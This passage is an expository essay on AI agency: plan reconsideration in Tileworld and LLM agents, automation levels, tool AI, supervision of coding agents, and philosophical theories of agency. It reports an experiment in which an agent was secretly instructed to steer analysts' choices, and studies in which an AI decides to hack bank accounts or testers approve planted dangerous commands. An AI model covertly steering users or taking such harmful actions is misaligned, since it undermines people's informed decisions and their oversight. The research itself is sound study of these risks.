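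Schut and Wooldridge later ran similar experiments and reported when the advantage shifts between a bold agent and a cautious one. Holes appear and disappear on a grid 20 squares wide, and the agent scores by reaching a hole before it disappears. It plans a route to the nearest hole and moves one square at a time, in any direction including diagonally. The bold agent finishes each plan before making a new one, while the cautious agent makes a new plan before every move. They varied the grid's rate of change, which they call dynamism, from 1 to 80, and the time needed to make a plan from 0 to 4 time steps. They ran 25 trials of 15,000 time steps and measured each agent's score as a share of the score it could have achieved.

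When planning took no time, the bold agent did better on slowly changing grids, and the cautious agent did better once dynamism passed about 28. Holes lasted between 240 and 960 ticks of the grid's clock. If dynamism is the number of ticks per move, a hole at dynamism 28 lasted roughly 9 to 34 moves, and crossing the grid took up to 19 moves. The bold agent therefore lost its advantage at about the point where a hole was likely to disappear before a distant agent could reach it.

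Boldness helped even when planning took no time, which is odd. One possible reason is that the cautious agent turned toward each nearer hole as it appeared and wasted the moves it had already made toward another.

Planning time hurt the cautious agent most. When each plan took four time steps to make, the agent spent four steps planning for every step it moved.

### What a check is worth

Schut and Wooldridge also built an adaptive agent that chose for itself when to deliberate. They took the method from Russell and Wefald, who treat deliberation as an action with a value of its own:

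value of deliberating = expected improvement in the next action − cost of the time spent

The agent deliberates if the value is positive, and otherwise takes the next step in its plan.

Suppose the travel program intends to book Flight A and there is a 0.3 probability that the fare has risen from 300 to 350 euros. If it has, switching to Flight B gains 20 euros. If it hasn't, checking changes nothing. A check is therefore worth at most

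0.3 × 20 = 6 euros

Checking is worth less if the program might misread the page or if Flight B's fare might also have risen. The program should not check if doing so costs more than 6 euros, for example because the last seat might sell during the delay.

Suppose each check costs 1 euro, and a check just before payment catches any rise.

| When the program checks the fare | Expected value of the trip, less the cost of checking |
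|---|---|
| Never | 255 euros |
| Once, just before paying | 260 euros |
| Before each of the twelve steps | 249 euros |

The program that checks most often does worse than the one that never checks. The timing of checks also matters, because a check at the first step would miss a rise at the tenth, and a check after payment may be too late to save anything.

The rule is hard to apply because the program has to estimate the value of reconsidering its plan before it does so. The adaptive agent in Tileworld made a rough estimate by dividing the average distance to a square on the grid by the number of holes that had probably appeared since it last deliberated. It reconsidered if its current target was farther away than the result. With an average distance of 10 and two new holes, the result is 5, so the agent would reconsider a target 8 squares away but keep going toward one 3 squares away.

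When planning took no time, this agent outperformed the other two at every rate of change. As planning took longer, its score came close to the bold agent's, although it made far fewer moves. The researchers gave it a considerable advantage by telling it how often holes appeared and disappeared, whereas a travel program would have to learn how often fares change.

As one would expect, the adaptive agent became less committed as the grid changed faster. It also became less committed as planning took longer. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more can happen during a long planning period, so the agent does better to replan sooner. But the estimate they programmed for the value of deliberating leaves out planning time. Longer planning lets more holes appear, which raises the estimate, and nothing is subtracted for the time spent deliberating. The second result may therefore come from this omission,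 and slow planning could still be a good reason to keep a plan.

### Fixed plans, ReAct and revised plans

Designers of language-model agents also have to choose when an agent should reconsider its plan. In the simplest design, the model writes a full plan in advance and the harness carries it out without reconsidering it. In ReAct, the model reasons again before every action. In a third design, the agent stores an explicit plan and revises it either on a schedule or when something goes wrong.

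Researchers disagree about how to classify ReAct. *Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2025) describes it as always planning, while *PilotRL* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) classifies it as having no global plan because its reasoning concerns only the next action. The first description refers to how often the agent reasons, and the second to how far ahead. For example, a ReAct agent that writes a note such as "next, open the search page" before every click reasons at every step but commits to nothing beyond the next click. Its earlier reasoning stays in the context and may influence later steps, but this commits it only weakly. In Oota and colleagues' tests, ReAct agents often departed even from a plan they had declared.

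Lu and colleagues compared ReAct with their own design, AdaPlan, in which the model writes a plan for the whole task and revises the remaining steps after each action. They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on six sets of tasks, without further training. AdaPlan scored higher in all 18 comparisons, by 0.4 to 12.8 percentage points. With a model they had trained, AdaPlan used about 450 tokens on complex tasks, compared with about 560 for ReAct, because it needed fewer steps. On short tasks it used more tokens than ReAct, about 300 compared with 180.

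### How often language-model agents should replan

Paglieri and colleagues set out the costs and benefits in much the same way as Schut and Wooldridge. The benefit of a new plan is the expected future reward under it, minus the expected reward under the old one. The cost has three parts: the tokens the model generates, the delay, and the instability that comes from changing course. They express the last part as

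instability cost = k × f × (1 − Q)

Here f is how often the agent plans, Q is the average quality of its plans and k is a constant. If Q runs from 0 to 1, an agent that replans every four steps with plans of quality 0.6 has the same instability cost as one that replans at every step with plans of quality 0.9. The formula is conceptual, and the researchers did not calculate it during training.

In a test of planning frequency, Llama-3.3-70B played 100 games of Crafter under each policy. Crafter is a game similar to Minecraft in which the player gathers resources, makes tools and fights off creatures.

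| When the model planned | Score | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Every four steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |

Planning every four steps gave the best score. Planning at every step used more than three times as many tokens and scored worse, though still slightly better than not planning at all, and the differences in score are small.

Planning too often seems to do harm by making behaviour unstable. In a second task, the model had to navigate a network while seeing only the nearby part. Agents that planned at every step doubled back the most, but those that never planned also doubled back often, so a moderate amount of planning made behaviour steadier. In both tasks the environment paused until the model acted, so delay had no penalty, and Bratman and colleagues' argument from limited time cannot explain the harm from overplanning here.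 Committing to a plan also helps when an agent's judgments vary from one moment to the next, as in the travel program that needed 56 steps.

The best planning frequency was different for other models. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B did worse in Crafter the more it planned. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the network task with one plan or none, perhaps because the task was too easy to need more. Some of its losses in Crafter occurred because it sometimes confused the marker for a plan with other markers it had learned in training.

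Models told to plan "only when necessary" tended to plan either always or never. Paglieri and colleagues had more success training the 8B model, first on 1,024 example games in which a larger model had planned at varying intervals, and then with reinforcement learning. The resulting agent decided for itself when to plan and scored 0.387 with about 1,700 tokens, compared with 0.298 for an agent trained the same way without plans. With reinforcement learning alone, the agent that planned scored lower (0.210) than the one that did not (0.274). An agent evidently has to be able to make useful plans before it can learn when to plan.

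Lu and colleagues found that their trained 8B model did better in BabyAI, a set of tasks in which an agent follows instructions in a grid of rooms, when they had it update its plan more often.

| Plan updated | Success rate (per cent) | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Every five steps | 53.28 | 24.5 |
| Every two steps | 62.57 | 18.2 |
| Every step | 68.24 | 15.8 |

This model was trained to update its plan at every step, so less frequent updates tested it under unfamiliar conditions. The 68.24 also appears among the paper's main results, where the score combines task completion with efficiency. Part of the drop at lower frequencies may therefore reflect longer routes rather than more failures.

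These results are compatible with those from Crafter. Lu and colleagues' training rewarded good plans and close agreement between plan and action, which should reduce the instability that comes from frequent replanning. The 70B model in Crafter had no such training. Separating the effects would require training one model at each planning frequency and testing every version on the same tasks.

An agent can also check its progress often and revise its plan rarely. In *Agentic Robot* (2025), a robot system used a second model to verify progress every 10, 20 or 50 steps. The system succeeded on 61.8 per cent of long tasks with checks every 20 steps and 55.8 per cent with checks every 50. Checking every 10 steps brought no further gain and made the runs longer. *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making* (2026) describes an agent that calls a critic, which is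 the same model with different instructions, only at some points. The agent succeeded on 78.3 per cent of ALFWorld's household tasks, with about 2.1 calls to the critic per task.

### How far uncertainty determines the best design

*Introducing the Tileworld* hypothesized that the best strategy for controlling deliberation depends largely on the agent's environment. The grid experiments support this well, because the researchers could vary how fast the grid changed and keep everything else the same.

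The evidence from language models is less direct. Oota and colleagues found that following a fixed plan strictly helped DeepSeek-V4-Flash with household tasks and hurt it on websites. This fits the hypothesis, but those tasks differ in many ways besides uncertainty. In Crafter, the best planning frequency changed when Paglieri and colleagues changed the model but not the game, so the environment cannot be the only factor. The quality of the agent's plans matters too. None of these language-model experiments varied the rate of change while holding the model and the task fixed. An experiment could do this on a simulated booking site by changing fares at 0, 10 or 30 per cent of steps and testing several planning frequencies at each setting.

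"Uncertain" also covers conditions that call for different policies. In the network task, the agent was uncertain because it could see only part of the network. It should change its plan when it discovers a dead end, and replanning at fixed intervals in between adds little. Fares, by contrast, can change without any notice to the program. The travel program should reconsider its choice at once if a page shows that Flight A has sold out, but it should also recheck the fare before it pays, even if nothing seems to have gone wrong.

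## Dividing the components between people and machines

Different parties can do the deciding, acting and adjusting. A user may choose a flight, a travel program may book it, and a travel agency may watch for cancellations. If the airline cancels the flight, the agency will know, but only the user can choose another, so the arrangement works only if she finds out in time.

### Four functions

Engineers who design cockpits and control rooms faced this problem long before language models existed. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work that a machine can take over into four functions:

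1. acquiring information, such as collecting fares and timetables;
2. analysing it, for example by estimating how likely each flight is to be on time;
3. selecting a decision;
4. implementing the decision.

A designer can automate each function to a different degree. For selecting, the model uses a ten-level scale derived from 1978 work by Sheridan and William Verplank. At level 1 the computer gives no help, and at level 4 it suggests one option. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a set time. At level 7 it acts and then tells the person, at level 8 it tells the person only if asked, and at level 10 it ignores the person. From level 5 upward, the scale also specifies who implements the decision, so it does not measure selection alone.

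Selecting corresponds to decision-making and implementing to execution, much like the split that Bennett and colleagues found in studies of people. Responsiveness has no function of its own, because watching for a fare change is acquiring information again and choosing a new flight is selecting again. A designer who uses the model should therefore go through the four functions twice, once for the original booking and once for whatever happens afterwards.

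Parasuraman and colleagues' main advice was to evaluate each degree of automation by its effect on the people involved, because automation changes their work as well as replacing some of it. A user who no longer searches for flights has to judge whether the program searched properly, and she may have less information for doing so. In their model, the reliability of the automation and the harm a wrong decision could do also matter.

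### Four versions of the travel program

The four versions below all collect the fares and estimate the chance of delay. They differ in how long they keep doing so and in who does the rest.

| Version | Acquiring and analysing | Selecting | Implementing | Watching after the booking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Once, on request | Program suggests, user chooses (level 4) | User | User |
| Books on approval | Once, on request | Program suggests, user approves (level 5) | Program | User |
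| Books within a limit | Once, on request | Program chooses if the fare is under 400 euros, then tells the user (level 7) | Program | User |
| Books and rebooks unasked | Continually, until the trip ends | Program chooses and reports if asked (level 8) | Program | Program |

Suppose Flight A's fare rises from 300 to 350 euros at checkout, and the program does not repeat its comparison. The version that needs approval to book shows the user the new price before paying. The version with a spending limit pays at once because 350 euros is under its 400-euro limit, even though Flight B is now worth more to the user (240 euros, compared with 220 for Flight A).

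If the airline cancels Flight A at two in the morning, only the version that rebooks automatically can act before the user wakes up. It buys a ticket for Flight B for 180 euros. The ticket saves the trip, but it is wasted if the user heard the previous evening that the meeting had moved online and saw no reason to tell a program that had not prompted her. Automating all four functions gives the fastest response, but it also removes the occasions when the user would have shared what she knew.

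### What a single scale hides

Many schemes put the whole division on one scale. The best known is the standard for driving automation from SAE International, an engineering association, which runs from level 0 to level 5. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver monitors the road and corrects the car when needed. At level 3, the car also monitors the road, but the driver must take over when the car signals. At level 4, nobody needs to take over as long as the car stays within set conditions, such as a mapped city. At level 5, the car can drive anywhere a person could.

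Moving from level 2 to level 3 changes who watches for trouble, which is a matter of responsiveness, but it need not change how the car steers or brakes. Moving from level 3 to level 4 changes who handles failures of the automation. The single number works because the standard uses a fixed list of driving tasks and specifies who performs each one at every level.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng, McDonald and Zhang define five levels by the user's role. The user is an operator who directs the work, a collaborator who shares it, a consultant whom the agent asks for preferences and expertise, an approver who steps in at risky or blocked points, or an observer who can only monitor the agent and stop it. They treat the level as a design choice separate from the agent's ability, so a developer could offer the same model at any level.

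These roles are easy to understand and would suit a simple rule, such as requiring an approver for every payment over 1,000 euros. But programs at the same level can divide the work very differently. Suppose two programs each need the user's approval once, so she is an approver in both cases. One asks her to approve its choice of Flight A over Flight B, then pays whatever price appears at checkout. The other chooses Flight A without consulting her and asks for permission only before paying.

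When the fare rises to 350 euros, the program that asked the user about the flight pays the extra 50 euros without telling her, so it needs a price check before payment. The program that asks about the payment shows her the new fare but not the fare for Flight B, so she cannot tell that Flight B is now the better choice. If she refuses, she has no ticket. This program needs to display the alternative. The difference is visible under the four functions because the user's part in selecting is recorded separately from her part in implementing. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profiles also avoid a single score, but they put all freedom from outside direction under "autonomy", so both programs could get the same rating.

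### Systems that only advise or predict

Some researchers have proposed leaving implementation to people as a safety measure. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for this in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012). He contrasted an agent, which calculates the best action and carries it out, with a tool, which makes the same calculation but shows the user the result, along with the likely consequences and the alternatives. His example was Google Maps, which works out a route and displays it but does not drive the car. In the four-function model, tool AI automates everything up to and including a suggested decision, as the adviser version of the travel program does.

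In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues (2025) would give the machine an even smaller role. They worry that very capable agents could come to pursue goals that nobody intended, so they propose a non-agentic "Scientist AI" that explains the world without acting in it. It combines a world model, which generates theories to account for data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Both represent their uncertainty explicitly. Asked about the flights, such a system would report that Flight A has a 0.95 probability of arriving on time. It would not recommend Flight A, because a recommendation requires a view about how much punctuality matters.

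One proposal is to use the Scientist AI as a guardrail on an ordinary agent. Before the agent acts, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and other software blocks the action if the estimate is too high. The estimate then affects what happens in the world, so the combined system may be an agent even if the Scientist AI alone is not.

Either proposal is easy to undo. A programmer could ask the tool for the best flight, or find it by calculating expected values from the predictor's answers about each flight, and then send the result to a booking script. Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that people would have strong reasons to do this. A system that doesn't have to wait for a person is faster and more profitable, and one that chooses its own actions can also gather the information it most needs for learning.

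### When advice works like action

A more basic objection is that advice can have the same effects as action. If the user buys whatever the adviser recommends, the airline's records look the same as if the program had booked the ticket itself. This can also happen when the stakes are far higher. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, which is to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) warn in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that the presence of an operator does not guarantee human oversight. Operators can lose track of what such a system is doing, and delegation between agents leaves them less time to step in.

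An Anthropic experiment from October 2026 measured how much an agent could influence specialists who made the final decisions. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that 50 analysts used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to judge whether a fictional advisory service for farms should expand. They made four choices of method, each between two reasonable options. The researchers had secretly told the agent to favour one randomly chosen option in each pair, without misrepresenting the data.

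The analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Reversing the agent's preference would therefore have changed roughly 72 per cent of the choices (86 minus 14). Analysts who had already stated a view switched in 60 per cent of cases when the agent disagreed and 6 per cent when it agreed. Afterwards, 77 per cent of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, but only 15 per cent said where the arguments came from.

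The agent had less influence on the final recommendation, which depended more on the numerical results. According to Mediafax, 54 per cent of analysts supported extending the service to every farm when the agent favoured that option, and 36 per cent did when it favoured another. In a group of 50, a gap of that size could be due to chance.

The agent in the study helped to carry out the analysis as well as giving advice, so the study doesn't test advice alone. The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* reports that the researchers admitted they deliberately made the agent's preferences strong. Both options were reasonable, so the analysts also had little to lose by agreeing.

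Supporters of tool AI can answer that a person who usually agrees still limits what the system can do. A system that only advises cannot buy a thousand tickets in a minute, and the user can refuse any suggestion that looks wrong. The strength of this answer depends on how well the user can spot a bad suggestion, which requires time and some information that did not come from the program.

The case for Scientist AI relies less on refusals. A system that gives the same probability whether or not anyone will act on it is not choosing its answer to bring about an outcome, even if the answer is influential. In the experiment, the agent steered the analysts because the researchers had given it preferences. A predictor without preferences would not steer people towards any outcome, though they might accept its mistakes just as readily. It also has to handle predictions that affect whether they come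 true. If it tells ten thousand travellers that Flight B will sell out, they may rush to buy tickets and fill the flight. Designers could ask it what would happen if nobody saw the answer, but it is still unproven that they can train a very capable system to predict without acquiring aims of its own.

### How people supervise a coding agent

People using Claude Code can choose how to divide the work between themselves and Claude. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A language model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished, but only 20 per cent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

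Both figures are shares of decisions. Claude carried out the actions, about ten for each instruction. It took about eight actions per instruction when the user made more than 80 per cent of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80 per cent of the planning decisions.

By default, Claude Code used to ask for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approved 93 per cent of these requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives a figure of 97 per cent. A high approval rate does not prove that users were careless, because if one request in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99 per cent.

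Planting a dangerous command is a better test. For the August article, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor changed only the text on the screen, so nothing harmful could run. The testers rejected the command 143 times, or 13.6 per cent of the time. The rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

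The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing these requests with an automated check, so it would be useful for an independent group to repeat the test. Even so, the test shows that a person can have the power to approve every step but little effect on which steps happen.

Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented for approval, but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Plans probably contain more to disagree with, and a rejection may only be a request for changes. Still, the difference suggests that developers who want users to take part in decisions should ask them about the plan, where they have something to compare, before asking about each command.

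People can also supervise by watching the agent and interrupting it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Interruptions became more common too, from 5 per cent of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9 per cent among more experienced users. (A turn is the work that follows one instruction.)

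Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions in advance to stepping in when something goes wrong. Part of the increase may simply be because users who approve everything automatically have to interrupt the agent to stop it, whereas those who approve each step can refuse. People who found the agent frustrating may also have stopped using it before reaching 750 sessions.

Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32 per cent of interruptions. Another 17 per cent came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. When Claude stopped on its own, 35 per cent of stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches and 13 per cent were to clarify a vague request. On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted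 it. A user's share in the decisions therefore depends partly on whether the agent recognises a choice worth asking about. Claude also made these classifications, and they do not show whether it stopped at the right moments.

### How people assign causation

When a divided task ends in harm, people have to judge which party caused it. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments on these judgments with British and American participants. Each participant read a story in which hacked bank accounts led to financial losses, then rated each party from 0 to 100 for causality, blame and the ability to foresee the outcome. For each party, they also rated how likely the losses would have been without it.

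In the first experiment, a user told an AI to make money and the AI decided to hack the accounts. The 50 participants rated the AI's causality at 80.4 on average and the user's at 42.2. The second experiment varied who set the goal and who chose the means. In the third, an AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking.

| Who set the goal | Who chose the means | Who did the hacking | Human's causality rating | AI's causality rating |
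|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | AI | 82.0 | 62.2 |
| Human | AI | AI | 50.9 | 79.5 |
| AI | AI | AI | 48.0 | 78.1 |
| AI | AI | Human | 84.4 | 56.3 |
| AI | Human | Human | 92.7 | 27.4 |

Letting the AI choose the means changed the ratings a lot, but letting it set the goal as well made no significant further difference. However, the stories differed in more than who made which decisions. A user who orders a hack intends a crime, while one who only asks for money does not, so the ratings may reflect the user's guilty intent as much as the AI's agency. Carro and Lagnado consider intention part of the explanation. The paper reports recruiting 159 people for the second experiment but lists 162 in its three groups.

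When either a human or an AI specified a crime and the other carried it out, participants rated the human as more causal in both roles. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people regard a human as freer than an AI to refuse an order.

The fourth experiment added the company that developed the AI. The company had ignored a warning from its own tests in one story and skipped the tests in the other. Participants judged it a strong cause in both. Including the company lowered the user's ratings, especially when the user had asked only for money, but left the AI's largely unchanged. The evidence for this is harder to check, because the results text for the fourth experiment repeats the text for the fifth.

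In their fifth experiment, Carro and Lagnado divided the AI into a language model that interpreted the request and planned the steps, and an "agentic tool" that carried them out. When the user had asked only for money, participants held the tool more responsible for the losses than the language model, with causality ratings of 78.4 and 68.7. The user's rating was 25.0. When the user had ordered the hack, the two parts received similar ratings, and the user's was much higher, at 88.7.

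Describing the AI as two parts also seemed to halve the rating of the user who had asked only for money, from 50.9 to 25.0. But the two ratings came from separately recruited groups whose average ages differed by nearly eight years, so the description may not account for the whole drop.

No story included a person who approved the harmful step, so the experiments don't show how people would judge a user who clicked "approve" on a dangerous command that the agent had chosen, as 910 of the 1,053 testers did.

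## Whether the three components are enough for agency

Causing something does not make a thing an agent. Participants in Carro and Lagnado's experiments rated an AI as a strong cause of financial losses, but a storm can be one too. Unlike a storm, the travel program has all three components. Miehling and colleagues report general agreement that agency is the capacity to act independently, make decisions and influence an environment in pursuit of goals. In their view, definitions differ mainly in how much intentionality, purpose and autonomy they require. AI researchers tend to require less. Facal (2026) writes in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* that they often describe agents without presupposing subjectivity or robust moral responsibility.

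*Interrogating artificial agency* (Wong, 2025) separates two questions. The first is whether a system does something or it merely happens to the system, as when the climber's grip loosens. The second is whether the system can act at all. Philosophers seldom ask the second question about healthy adults, but it has to come first for a machine, because a payment cannot be the travel program's own action if the program cannot act.

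A thermostat executes and responds but has no options to compare. A chat model that answers a single prompt without tools selects an answer but changes little outside itself. The travel program and the company that sells it both have all three components. In the company, the board makes decisions, the staff carry them out and the accounts provide feedback.

### The standard view

The standard view in philosophy comes from Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. Critics of machine agency use it in an argument like this:

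1. An agent is something that can act intentionally.
2. Acting intentionally means acting because of one's own beliefs, desires or intentions, which must cause the action in the right way.
3. Current machines have no beliefs, desires or intentions of their own.
4. Current machines are therefore not agents.

In *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, Longin (2020) explains the third premise through intentionality, the property of being about something. A map is about a city only because people made it and use it that way. By this argument, the travel program's figure of 0.95 is about punctuality only because people treat it that way. Longin thinks systems that learn have the same limitation as systems that follow written rules.

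The thermostat, the chat model and the travel program do not qualify as agents on this argument, but philosophers disagree about the company. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) summarises the dispute. Peter French argued that a company's organisation chart and decision rules turn its members' intentions into a decision of the company itself. Manuel Velasquez replied that a company's actions always originate in its members. He argued that only the members have conscious minds, so people can ascribe intentions to the company only in an "as if" sense.

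The third premise can be challenged. If the program learned the figure of 0.95 from thousands of flights, that figure, unlike a map, will change when the airline's punctuality changes and will affect what the program books even if nobody reads it. Someone can also accept the first two premises and still look for agency in machines. *Active Inference* (2026) takes agency to be the capacity for intentional action caused by mental states, and proposes to assess AI systems for it.

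The first premise may exclude too much. Longin points out that most everyday human actions are automatic, and that people still regard young children as agents. Wong cites the philosopher Tyler Burge's idea of primitive agency, under which simple actions need neither reasons nor a mind. Defenders can reply that the standard view concerns only full intentional action, but that reply allows for simpler agents, which could include some machines.

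As Wong summarises Anscombe's criterion, an action is intentional if the agent can say from its own perspective why it acted. A language-model agent can easily write "I booked Flight A because it is usually on time", but that may not be what determined the booking. In Okcu and colleagues' grid experiment, the model's preference had usually settled well before it stated its choice. A fluent explanation is therefore weak evidence that the agent acted for a reason.

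### Functional views

On a functional view, a system is an agent if its parts are organised in the right way, whatever they are made of. Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, describes this organisation along five dimensions:

- Goal-directedness means aiming for some state in many situations and maintaining it against disturbance. At a higher level, the system calculates the expected value of its actions.
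- Autonomy means being able to start one's own behaviour. Systems that rely more on learning and less on built-in knowledge have more of it.
- Efficacy means affecting the world without someone else's mediation.
- Planning requires a learned sensitivity to results that are useful only as steps toward something else.
- Intentionality means acting for reasons. Having beliefs and being able to reflect on one's reasons are enough for this, though Dung leaves open whether they are necessary.

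Dung treats only goal-directedness as necessary for agency. A robot that moves entirely at random is not an agent, however freely it moves. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, lacks efficacy but remains an agent, so execution is not strictly necessary on this account.

Dung attributes a goal to a system only when doing so helps to predict, understand or control its behaviour. By this test, tables and pocket calculators have no goals. The thermostat is a borderline case. It keeps a room at 20°C despite disturbances, but saying that it "wants" the room to be at 20°C predicts its behaviour no better than saying that it heats when the room is colder than that. The chat model has a minimal goal, which Dung identifies as predicting text accurately, but it lacks autonomy and efficacy. Tools give the travel program efficacy, but it still waits for a request.

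List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, sets three conditions for an intentional agent. It must have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on both. List argues that some companies meet these conditions:

1. Social scientists cannot make sense of how certain organised groups behave without treating them as agents.
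2. If an explanation cannot do without a property, that gives provisional grounds for believing that the property is real.
3. There are therefore provisional grounds for believing that these groups are agents.

The argument does not cover the pedestrians on a street, because calling them a single agent explains nothing. It also answers Velasquez, since a company's decision can differ from what most of its directors think. This can happen when three directors will approve the travel program's launch only if it is both reliable and legal.

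| Director | Is it reliable? | Is it legal? | Should the company launch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the directors must vote on reliability and legality separately, the company launches the program even though two of the three oppose the launch. List cites formal results of this kind to show that a group's attitude on an issue need not follow from its members' attitudes on that issue. Velasquez could still say that the directors' votes and the voting rule fully explain the launch, so the example does not settle whether the company is an additional agent.

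A thermostat appears to meet List's conditions for agency, since it has a temperature reading, a target and a switch that depends on both. However, List suggests that some systems with limited capacities are better seen as advanced tools than as autonomous agents.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi goes further in separating agency from the mind. *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (Floridi, 2023) argues that language models act successfully without being intelligent. A summary of one of his lectures, Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, describes AI as a new kind of agency that solves problems and shapes outcomes without understanding, intention or genuine reasoning. The 2023 article cites a chatbot's failure to name "Laura's mother's only daughter". Models have since improved too much for such failures to show a lack of intelligence, but the claim that success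 does not require understanding never depended on them.

van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, disagrees with Floridi that these models lack intelligence and also questions whether they are agents. For van Lier, an agent is something that things can be "up to". Which flight to book may be up to the travel program in the sense that its calculation settles the matter. Whether to book flights at all is up to the user.

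### Enactive views

Enactivists base agency on the way living things keep themselves going. Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde set out the best-known version in 2009. As Miehling and colleagues note, they objected that many definitions rely on undefined terms such as "action" and "goal". Longin and Fourie both summarise their three conditions:

- Individuality: the system separates itself from its surroundings, so its boundary does not depend on an observer.
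- Interactional asymmetry: the system actively regulates its exchanges with the environment.
- Normativity: it does so according to norms that come from the conditions of its own existence.

A bacterium builds its own membrane, swims toward sugar and dies if it finds none. So sugar is good for the bacterium regardless of what anyone thinks, whereas a thermostat's target of 20°C matters only to the people in the room.

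Fourie reports that Barandiaran and Almendros applied these conditions to current language models and concluded that they are not agents. Developers produce a chat model and technicians keep it running, so its own activity does not maintain it. It continues to exist whether its answers are right or wrong, and people set the standard for a good answer. It regulates its exchanges only in a limited way, because it does nothing until someone sends a prompt.

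Tools help with interactional asymmetry because the travel program can carry out many steps after one request. They do not help with the other two conditions. A missed meeting costs the user 600 euros but has no effect on the program's survival.

Longin argues that AI systems meet all three conditions because their hardware or software separates them from their environment, they use computing resources to affect it, and they have programmed goals. The last point is weak, because Longin also explains that the norms must come from the system itself. The company may have a better claim to agency, since it replaces its own staff and goes bankrupt if it keeps losing money, but laws and contracts largely determine where it begins and ends.

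Survival is also an uncertain basis for an agent's norms, because a person who dies saving a child is certainly acting. Enactivists can reply that human norms grow out of a whole way of life, but this weakens the link between norms and survival, which makes it less obvious that a machine could never develop norms of its own.

### Predictions and frames of reference

Dennett avoided the question of what goes on inside a system. His test, as quoted by List, is whether the system is "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance", which means predicting its behaviour by treating it as an agent with beliefs and goals. The solar system fails because physics predicts it better. *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025) gives the example of a thermostat, for which agency can be a useful abstraction even if the device has no literal desires or beliefs.

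The other three cases pass more easily. Someone who knows that the travel program assigns punctuality a value of 600 euros can predict, without seeing its code, that it will drop Flight A once the fare exceeds 330 euros.

One objection is that the usefulness of attributing goals to a system depends on who is predicting its behaviour. An engineer with the code and unlimited time would not need to mention goals. Dung replies that the intentional stance picks out objective patterns in behaviour, which exist whether or not anyone takes that stance. List raises a different objection, that being interpretable as an agent is evidence of agency but is not the same thing as agency. For example, an observer could predict a remote-controlled robot very well by attributing beliefs and goals to it, but these belong to the person holding the controls.

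In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel and colleagues argue that agency depends on a chosen frame of reference, which includes where the system ends and its environment begins. The travel program's output is text if the frame contains only the language model, but a paid reservation if the frame also contains the harness. Each of the four cases can therefore pass in one frame and fail in another.

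Whether a system counts as an agent depends on the frame of reference, but some answers are still better than others. A train passenger is at rest relative to the seat and moving relative to the ground, and both statements are precise. Physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, but researchers have no such rules for agency. Anyone who calls a system an agent should therefore state the frame and give a reason for choosing it.

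### Agency as something people attribute

Some sociologists and anthropologists reject the idea that agency is a property of a single system. Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, argue that agency is something people attribute to one another, and that the attribution varies with the observer and the setting. They recommend studying when people start to treat AI systems as agents who can be held accountable, a process that the sociologist Fabian Anicker and colleagues call social licensing. One study that Timaite and Castelle cite found that chatbots seemed agentic to only some of the people who talked to them.

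Timaite and Castelle also object to talk of "increasing" agency. Their main example is *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan and colleagues, 2023), which associates increasing agency with features such as long-term planning. Timaite and Castelle warn that companies could use the language of agency to shift blame from themselves to their software.

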